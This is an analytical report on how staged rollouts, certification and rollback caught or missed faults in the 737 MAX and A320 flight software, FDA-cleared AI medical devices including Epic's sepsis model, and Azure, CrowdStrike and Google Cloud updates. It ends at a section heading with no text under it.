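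The aircraft also failed to meet a written requirement for an alert telling pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On most of the fleet the alert did not work, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing found the fault in August 2017, a few months after deliveries began, and planned to correct it in an update due in 2020. It told the FAA only after the first crash. Use in service had exposed the defect, but nobody with the power to stop deliveries treated it as a reason to stop them.

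### Two crashes in less than five months

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a newly fitted sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. KNKT found that the captain's fault report mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings but left out the shaking control column and the crew's use of the cut-off switches. Mechanics worked on the reported faults and returned the aircraft to service. The next morning it took off as Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

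On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency order with instructions for pilots on recognising and countering the failure. According to the House committee, FAA analysts then estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged could lead to as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA relied on the instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software.

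The estimate assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for some 45 years. Fifteen crashes over that period is one per 14,400 aircraft-years. About 300 aircraft were in service over the next four months, so at a steady rate, the chance of another crash in that time was less than 1%. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor fault, killing 157 people. It is much more likely that the estimate was too low than that the FAA was extremely unlucky.

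The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The temporary remedy repeated the original mistake of assuming how pilots would cope with the failure.

Other regulators began grounding the aircraft on 11 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The agency approved the 737 MAX's return in November 2020 with software that compared both sensors, acted only once per event, and let the pilots overpower it with the control column.

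### What a staged entry into service could have changed

A slower introduction would probably not have exposed the problem sooner. Judging by Boeing's deliveries, the fleet had accumulated roughly 140 aircraft-years of service before the flight from Bali. A first stage limited to 20 aircraft would have taken about seven years to reach that total. If that stage had lasted only a few months, it would very likely have ended without a false activation, and the next stage would have begun.

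A rule about what to do after a failure could have made more difference. The flight from Bali revealed the danger without killing anyone, which is what a staged release is supposed to achieve. The aircraft's recorder held the evidence, but nobody examined it before the next flight. A staged introduction that required someone to analyse the recorded data after every serious warning might have kept that aircraft on the ground. This rule would have been unusually strict for an airliner, and someone would have had to finish the analysis overnight.

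There was more time to act after the first crash. A staged release would normally stop expanding if a failure this severe was unexplained or uncorrected. Boeing instead delivered over 100 more aircraft in the next four months, bringing the fleet to 387. Halting deliveries alone would still have left most of the fleet flying. To prevent the second crash, the FAA would have had to ground aircraft already in service, which it could also do under certification.

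Catching the problem before release would have prevented the most harm. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them a faulty sensor with all the warnings it triggers, and timed their response. Such a test would have exposed the software to typical users, which is a strength of staged deployment, without putting passengers at risk.

### The A320 upset of October 2025

Pilots control the A320 through computers, including two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move surfaces on the tail and wings. The update at issue, a software standard called L104, was a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it as new in February 2024 and describes how it delays a stall by limiting how far pilots can raise the nose when other failures disable some of the aircraft's normal protections.

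On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without any command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude and 22 of the 124 people aboard had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the safety board's records. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent within about five seconds. The crew diverted to Tampa.

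The airline's mechanics traced the fault to the second ELAC and replaced it. According to their report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the system then passed its test and was fit for further service. The matter could have ended with that repair, but the upset had injured people, and the NTSB opened an investigation the next day. On 7 November it suggested that the descent had probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

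Airbus tried to reproduce the event on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. According to SIDC, the tests ruled out every explanation except a single-event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), its notice to airlines that day, traced the weakness to one type of ELAC running L104 and found earlier software versions unaffected. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the tail surfaces could move violently enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

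The Sun may not have caused the upset. The University of Surrey called Airbus' reference to intense radiation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation levels at that altitude were normal on 30 October. SIDC considers a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, more plausible. If so, the trigger was something aircraft are exposed to on ordinary flights. Twelve days after the upset, while airlines were still using L104, a solar storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level. Airbus' alert, sent 17 days after the storm, describes only the one upset.

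In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains why certified software should have survived such a strike. Airliners normally have several computer channels that perform the same calculation, so the healthy ones can outvote a corrupted one. Software can add protection by keeping three copies of each critical value and repairing any copy that differs from the others. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, used this technique on the Airbus A380's landing gear in the early 2000s because the regulator required it. Airbus has not published the details of L104, but Daniels guesses that it added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own.

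If he is right, the problem with L104 came from a missing or inadequate requirement and a rare trigger. Engineers knew about the trigger and had official guidance on it, so a tester could have looked for the weakness by corrupting values in memory. That would have been far quicker than waiting for a particle to strike the right place.

Revealing the problem in service would have taken a great deal of flying. If an average of 3,000 aircraft had L104 over the 20 months before the upset, and each flew eight hours a day, they would have flown about 15 million hours with one known upset. At that rate, a canary stage of 60 aircraft over three months would have flown about 43,000 hours and had roughly a 0.3% chance of an upset. A single event gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would have been only about 3%.

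According to the latest NTSB account, the cause is still under investigation and the design of the ELAC software is a possible contributing factor. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in July 2026, also calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install newer standards as well as the old one.

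### Detection lag and rollback compared

Airbus told airlines to return to the previous software standard, L103+, before each aircraft's next flight, and estimated that the job would take three hours of labour. EASA made the instruction compulsory the same day. Until the change was made, it allowed only short flights without passengers to reach a repair base. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected aircraft needed only a brief grounding to reload the earlier software. Airlines had to replace the computers on aircraft that could not load it. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change.

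| | 737 MAX | A320 with L104 |
|---|---|---|
| First known failure in service | 28 October 2018 | 30 October 2025 |
| Regulator's first emergency order | After 10 days: instructions for pilots | After 29 days: remove the software |
| Use of the suspect software ended | After 136 days in the US, by grounding | After 32 days on nearly all aircraft |
| Harm before then | 346 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
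| Return to normal flying | From November 2020, with redesigned software | Mostly within days, with earlier software |

The authorities identified the danger sooner in the 737 MAX than in the A320, but Airbus and the regulators responded better to the A320 fault. They acted on the worst it might do, although the only known case had been mild and its cause was still uncertain. After a 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people, the FAA largely understood how the fault worked but relied on pilots to contain it.

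The A320's detection lag may have been longer than the table shows. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which developed the ELAC computer. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that they allege JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault in the ELACs that changed the aircraft's pitch. No investigator has confirmed this, but if it is true, earlier failures went unrecognised.

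Airbus could also act quickly because airlines could reinstall L103+, a certified standard they already knew, before anyone had fully explained the upset. Boeing had no certified version without MCAS to return to. The 737 MAX met the handling rules partly through MCAS, so removing it would have left an aircraft that the FAA had not approved. The fleet could either keep flying with a known hazard or be grounded until Boeing had designed a replacement and the FAA had certified it.

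The A320 rollback removed the protection that L104 had added. According to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), 20% of the A320 fleet had the new pitch limit early in the year, although the recalled aircraft had made up roughly half of the fleet. Airlines accepted a slightly greater risk of a stall after other failures in exchange for removing a fault that might break up an aircraft in flight.

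## Medical software: what surfaces after clearance

Most medical software reaches the American market because its manufacturer argues that it resembles something already on sale. This is easier than arguing that each system is safe enough, as an aircraft manufacturer must. Some proposals for regulating AI take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model, and its decades of recall records show what this kind of certification misses.

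### Clearance, approval and recall

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate, but its manufacturer must show directly that it is safe and effective. The highest-risk devices, such as many implants, need full approval, for which manufacturers usually submit clinical trials. After release, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. They recall devices that prove faulty, and a software recall often means correcting the software in place.

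Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the 510(k) route doesn't require manufacturers to test their devices prospectively on people. A new device can also inherit gaps in evidence from its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, which may have had little clinical testing itself. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the scale of the problem in its title.

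A new device can be cleared even if it only loosely resembles its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with. One example is Bayesian Health's software, cleared in April 2026, which monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the clearance documents. The predicate calculates a patient's risk from up to 22 inputs when a doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Bayesian's device uses 115 inputs and monitors adults throughout their hospital stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

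The FDA considered test results as well as resemblance. Bayesian tested the device on records of 7,732 past hospital encounters. The device identified 79.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.7% of its flags were correct. Innolitics lists a target of more than 80% for the lower confidence limit on the share of cases identified. If that listing is right, the device missed the target and the FDA cleared it anyway. The review took nearly 14 months from application to decision, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026).

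### Fifteen years of software recalls

Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined 383 recalls made between 1983 and 1997 because of software faults. The devices included insulin pumps, pacemakers and ultrasound scanners. Manufacturers had found some of the faults during final testing or installation and others when the devices were in use. None of the faults had caused a death or serious injury.

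The recall notices gave enough information to classify 342 of the faults. Logic errors made up 43%, and in many of these the software mishandled an unusual condition or a combination of conditions. Calculation errors made up 24%, and 6% came from changes made without checking their effects on the rest of the program. Only 4% were classified as faults in the requirements, but Wallace and Kuhn suspected that many logic errors began as faults in the requirements. The contrast with Prokop's aerospace incidents, where missing requirements were a common cause, may therefore be smaller than it looks.

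For 109 of the failures, the notice also described what triggered them. Some needed a single condition, such as old electrodes, and others needed two at once. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow rate was below 2.2 litres a minute. Only three failures needed more than two conditions. The most complicated, in a drug pump, needed four: the patient had requested a dose, 31 days had passed, nobody had changed the pump's clock, and the battery was charged. Wallace and Kuhn conclude that tests covering every pair of settings could have found 98% of the 109 failures, although 106 of 109 is 97%.

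Covering every pair of settings takes few tests. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible settings for each has 10²⁰ combinations, far too many to test. But there are only 190 pairs of inputs and 100 ways to set each pair, which makes 19,000 pairs of settings. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 of these pairs. In principle 100 tests might be enough, and Wallace and Kuhn cite a method that needs 180.

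This is evidence for better testing before release rather than for more exposure. Suppose hospital staff use each of two settings in one session out of 100, independently. They use both in one session out of 10,000, so by the rule of three a hospital would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that depends on both. A tester who covers every pair of settings is certain to trigger it within 180 runs. A small early release would probably miss the fault, and a large one would find it by exposing patients to it.

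The 98% is probably too optimistic as an estimate for all the recalls, because the other 233 notices often contained little more than "software error", and a simple trigger is easier to describe than a complicated one. The method also needs a list of inputs and their settings, which exists for a ventilator but not for a conversation with a language model.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In November 2024, Lee and colleagues compared the FDA's list of 950 AI-enabled devices with its recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. The largest group, 109 events, involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

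Of the 182 events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of clearance, about double the rate that earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. Counting each device only once, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the five-year risk falls in the first year. Faults that appear this early probably occur fairly often, so a realistic trial or a small first stage would have had a good chance of finding them. Finding a fault did not always lead to a quick remedy, as 108 of the recalls were still open at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years.

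Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The second option would make clearance more like a staged release than a single decision.

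Missing validation and recalls tended to occur together after Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of manufacturer, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This observational link cannot show that a trial would have prevented any particular recall. The researchers could not adjust for how much hospitals used each device, and faults have more chances to surface in a widely used device. This may help explain why being made by a publicly traded company had an even stronger link with recall, at 5.9 times the odds.

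Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. In their sample of 903 devices, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. After statistical adjustment for this and many other factors, devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

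That model may underestimate the effect of testing. It shrinks weak associations towards zero, and it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release, which poor testing may have caused. Together, the two studies make it likely that manufacturers recall untested devices more often, but the size of the effect and how much of it testing could remove are both very uncertain.

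Ren and colleagues also found that the most commonly reported problem with recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, concerned how people used them. They suggest that such problems may arise when a hospital uses a device in conditions unlike those it was developed in, which would be distribution shift.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

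The FDA had not cleared the Epic model. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many sepsis tools have operated without FDA review because suppliers treated them as general decision support. The law exempts some software of this kind. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, as one condition, clinicians must be able to review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA made clear in 2022 that it regards software that produces a risk score as a device. The Epic model's history therefore tests a supplier's own validation and provides little direct evidence about certification.

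Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 admissions to their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

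The model raised alerts for 18% of admissions but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

The main cause of this result seems to have been a poorly defined target (a wrong requirement, in the terms used earlier), though writers often cite the result as an example of distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and was scored as correct when it agreed with them.

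Epic objected that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also pointed to a sample of 11,500 patients in which the model was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That evaluation identified sepsis from diagnosis codes, and by that standard the model caught 86% of cases. The gap between 86% and 33% suggests that results can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined, although the hospitals and thresholds also differed.

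Certification might have exposed the problem, because an outside examiner can question the definition of sepsis. Suchi Saria, Bayesian Health's founder, told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with the FDA on issues including reliable definitions of sepsis. For Bayesian's clearance study, physicians reviewed cases to decide which patients had it. Even so, roughly seven in eight of the device's flags were false alarms.

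#### The shift that nurses noticed

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a clearer case of distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

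Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been accurate. But even an accurate alert could mislead staff whose procedures assumed a bacterial infection.

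Staff noticed the surge in alerts within weeks because it interrupted their work. The missed cases had been accumulating since 2018, but the Michigan results did not appear until 2021. Nurses cannot see that an alert is missing, so someone has to find these cases later by comparing the model's scores with what happened to the patients.

#### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers its live use at four health systems, over 227,091 hospital encounters. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, first ran it silently, calculating scores for real patients without showing them to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis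 Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 198,494 encounters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examines another silent run, at three hospitals that had not retrained the model.

The table counts each hospital stay once. The evaluations used different alert thresholds, so the last column allows only a rough comparison.

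| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | Original | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| University of Michigan | Original | 0.63 | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, live use | Revised and retrained | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent run | Revised and retrained | 0.85–0.94 | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, silent run | Revised, not retrained | 0.86 | 14.5% |

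The new version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the original at all four health systems in the live study, and the results were consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The results also varied a great deal between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a single national test could not have given a threshold that suited both.

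Averages over whole hospital stays can also make a model look better than it seems to the staff who receive its alerts. In the Mass General Brigham data, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. With the definition of sepsis used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. When Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

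In August 2025, almost three years after the improved model came out, more than 100 health care organisations still used the original, while 95 used the improved version.

### Approving updates in advance

A certificate for one fixed product is poorly suited to a model that each hospital retrains. Under the ordinary rules, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device must apply again. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application, and the FDA reviews them together. At the end of 2024, the agency finalised its recommendations on such plans for AI-enabled devices, part of an effort that TechTarget describes as simplifying approval while demand for the technology grew.

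In a plan, the manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company might plan to retrain a sepsis model on each new hospital's records. It would state in advance which data it will use, how it will define sepsis, and what share of cases the retrained model must catch. If a new version meets those conditions, the company can release it without another application. If the version fails, or the company wants to make a change outside the plan, the usual rules apply.

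The FDA therefore certifies the procedure for producing new versions as well as the first version. This allows frequent updates without leaving each decision entirely to the manufacturer, but a procedure that repeated Epic's original definition of sepsis would have allowed one misleading version after another. Such a procedure also doesn't help when the patients change and the software stays the same, as happened in 2020.

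Someone has to monitor the device to catch problems that surface after clearance. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device, including its performance after release. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure that performance in real use and detect when it deteriorates. Bayesian's work with the FDA also included a programme for monitoring its sepsis device after release, according to Saria.

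A model in use can alter the evidence used to monitor its accuracy. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those orders to decide whether a patient had sepsis, so a false alarm can be recorded as a success. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not rise after the new model arrived. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the four health systems were already relying on the alerts to care for patients.

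## Staged software updates: Azure, CrowdStrike and Google Cloud

Unlike the four health systems, large internet companies can easily run old and new software side by side, and do so many times a day. Microsoft has published figures on how often checking updates this way stops a bad one, and CrowdStrike and Google have explained how faulty updates reached their customers anyway.

### The steps of a canary release

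A canary release takes five steps:

1. Choose the first stage. Engineers decide which machines or users get the new version, how much traffic they will carry, and for how long. A team that releases every day can't leave one canary running for a week.
2. Run the old and new versions at the same time. Google advises against replacing the old version and comparing results before and after, because time is one of the biggest sources of change. After a Monday release, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend.
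3. Compare a few measures. Failed or slow requests usually mean trouble for users, whereas heavier processor use may not. Google suggests a dozen measures at most.
4. Wait. Some faults appear at once and others take hours. The period of measurement must also fit the canary. If engineers judge a 30-minute canary by the errors of the past hour, they will count errors from before it began.
5. Widen the release or roll it back. A first stage is small, so it suits only clear signs of trouble such as crashes. Later stages bring enough traffic to judge subtler measures.

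The two versions usually share databases and other services, so a bad canary can harm both. If both slow down together, the comparison shows no difference, which is why Google tells engineers to check fixed limits as well. Shared services can also spread damage beyond a small stage. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta in which engineers send recorded requests to an unreleased version of one service while it stays connected to other live services. One change sent malformed data to a shared prediction service, and the affected machines stopped working until they restarted. If a single bad request can disable a machine, a release with 1% of the traffic could disable far more than 1% of the machines.

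### Telling a fault from noise

Suppose a service normally fails one request in 1,000, and a bug in the new version makes it fail a further one in 10,000. A canary that receives 10,000 requests will produce about ten ordinary errors and one from the bug. The number of ordinary errors has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about √10, or 3.2. A version without the bug would produce 11 or more errors 42% of the time, so engineers can learn almost nothing from the extra error.

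More traffic helps because the bug's errors grow in proportion to the number of requests, n, while the noise grows only with its square root. For the extra errors to stand three standard deviations above normal, engineers need

0.0001 × n = 3 × √(0.001 × n)

which gives n = 900,000. A canary of that size would produce about 900 ordinary errors, with a standard deviation of 30, and 90 errors from the bug. If the service handles 1,000 requests a second and the canary gets 5% of them, this takes five hours. Even then, the total has only about an even chance of passing the threshold. A 95% chance takes about 2.2 million requests, or just over 12 hours.

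The traffic needed rises steeply as the bug gets rarer. A bug that makes one request in 1,000 fail needs 9,000 requests to reach three standard deviations, which the same canary receives in three minutes. A bug that makes one in 100,000 fail needs 90 million, which would take three weeks. Lowering the threshold would speed up detection but produce more false alarms, which are already a nuisance. With a dozen independent measures and 20 releases a day, a threshold of three standard deviations produces a false alarm about every three days.

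Sorting errors by kind works much better. If the bug produces an error message that the old version never produces, there is no background noise. The canary receives 30,000 requests in ten minutes, which by the rule of three gives a 95% chance of seeing the message at least once. But a person or program has to notice that the message is new.

### Microsoft's Gandalf system

By 2018, Microsoft was rolling out more than 300 software changes a day to Azure, its cloud computing service, and about 45% of Azure's clusters of machines received several on the same day. When machines began to fail, engineers had to work out which change was responsible, if any. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built for this. Few companies seem to have published comparable measurements.

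An Azure update goes through a test environment, a canary and a pilot, and then reaches the production regions in waves. Gandalf watches throughout and works in four steps:

1. Detect unusual faults. It groups similar error messages together and uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each group should occur. It flags a count that differs from the forecast by more than four standard deviations. Azure has over 2,000 fault types. If Gandalf counted each one hourly and the noise followed a bell curve, a threshold of three would flag about 65 harmless rises a day, and a threshold of four only one or two.
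2. Compare times. Each fault counts as a vote against every component updated earlier on the same machine. It counts as a veto, in the component's favour, if the update came later, since an update cannot cause a fault that precedes it.
3. Compare places. If fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received an update, Gandalf drops that update as a suspect. It blames the remaining one with the highest score, and gradually discounts older updates.
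4. Judge the impact. A statistical classifier trained on past cases considers how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects, and decides whether to stop the update.

The score in the second step adds up several time windows. With P votes and V vetoes, each window contributes

w × log((P − V + 1) / (V + 1))

The weight w is 8 for faults within an hour of the update, 4 for those within a day, 2 for those within three days, and 1 for the whole period since. If an update collects 40 votes in its first hour, that window contributes 29.7 (using natural logarithms) when there are no vetoes and only 0.8 when there are 19. Many faults before the update therefore almost clear it of suspicion.

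Gandalf runs a quick version of this analysis on data from the hour before and after each update, which produces a decision in about five minutes. It also runs a slower version on 30 days of data, which takes about three hours.

#### What it caught

Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software on the machines that host customers' programs. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%. Li and colleagues reported 100% recall, meaning that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, so the figure would not reflect smaller faults that Gandalf missed.

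Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 regional updates to the services that create and manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95%. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all updates without a missed fault. One miss occurred because the logs were incomplete. In the other, the faulty component reported a general timeout instead of a specific error.

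Most of the faults Gandalf caught were compatibility problems. Some updates had passed tests on the latest hardware and software but failed on older machines. Others broke the agreed format for exchanging data with another component, so the failure appeared elsewhere. In one such case, Gandalf stopped an update in the canary regions, but the team responsible thought the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to override the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again in the pilot regions, and the team investigated and found its update was at fault. The team had released a fix by the time customers in those regions reported problems.

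Gandalf could also trace some delayed faults. One update to networking software crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after installation because its upgrade script had missed one hardware version. In another case, an update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed until a later update tried to use it, and Gandalf incorrectly identified the later update as the cause.

Gandalf needed engineers to specify which errors mattered. In a test on updates from early 2019, its recall fell by 73% without the weights they had assigned to new kinds of fault.

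#### Newer figures from Meta

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change at the company as it rolls out. Meta cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. This rate is apparently the share of failed checks that were false alarms. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found that the reported rate was only slightly too low.

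Meta does not report overall recall, so the system may have become more accurate or may simply have raised fewer alarms. KL and colleagues warn that a check so loose that it never fires catches nothing, so before changing a check, engineers can run the new version on 30 days of past data to see which known incidents it would have caught. They can also switch off some checks for the smallest canaries, which get too little traffic to support a conclusion.

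### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor looks for attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New program code went first to CrowdStrike's staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for, had to keep pace with new attacks. They went through an automatic validator and then straight to customers.

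The underlying fault was in program code that had gone through every stage. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of content with 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed because the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, both in the tests and in four pieces of content released in March and April. The sensor therefore never tried to read the missing value.

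On 19 July CrowdStrike released content that required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it approved the content. The sensor supplied fewer, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike withdrew the content after 78 minutes. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices.

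The rollback protected only machines that had not yet received the content. On 29 July, ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

Certification also missed the fault. CrowdStrike puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's Windows certification programme, which tests it with the content available at the time. When the faulty version was tested, no content used the 21st field, and CrowdStrike could change the content afterwards without recertifying the sensor.

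Either regime could easily have caught this fault. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows reported that two programs were communicating, which happens routinely. Running the new content on a few of CrowdStrike's own machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault without harming any customer. CrowdStrike had tested the first content of this type that way, but relied on the validator and past success for later content. Even a canary release to one customer machine in 1,000 would have reduced crashes from 8.5 million to about 8,500.

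### Google Cloud, June 2025

The faulty code behind the Google Cloud outage had been released in stages. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's incident report. For each request to Google Cloud, a program checks whether the sender has permission and is within its quota, or usage limit. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. No policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part of the code didn't run during the rollout and every region looked healthy.

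On 12 June a new policy went live with some fields unintentionally left blank. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. The program tried to use the missing data, crashed, restarted and crashed again in all regions at once.

The fault had lain dormant for 14 days, but once it caused crashes, Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had built an emergency switch for the new check and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Some larger regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded a database. The outage also took down the system for informing customers, so Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

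Google says its engineers would have caught the fault early if they had put the new check behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on gradually for chosen projects and regions. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks how Google can know this, given that the code had been in production for two weeks without failing. Turning on the check for an internal project would have revealed the fault only if that project had a policy with blank fields. A flag could have limited the damage if the blank policy had arrived while the check was active in only a few regions. Once Google had turned the check on everywhere, the flag would have offered no more protection than the emergency switch.

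### A skipped stage and a stage without the trigger

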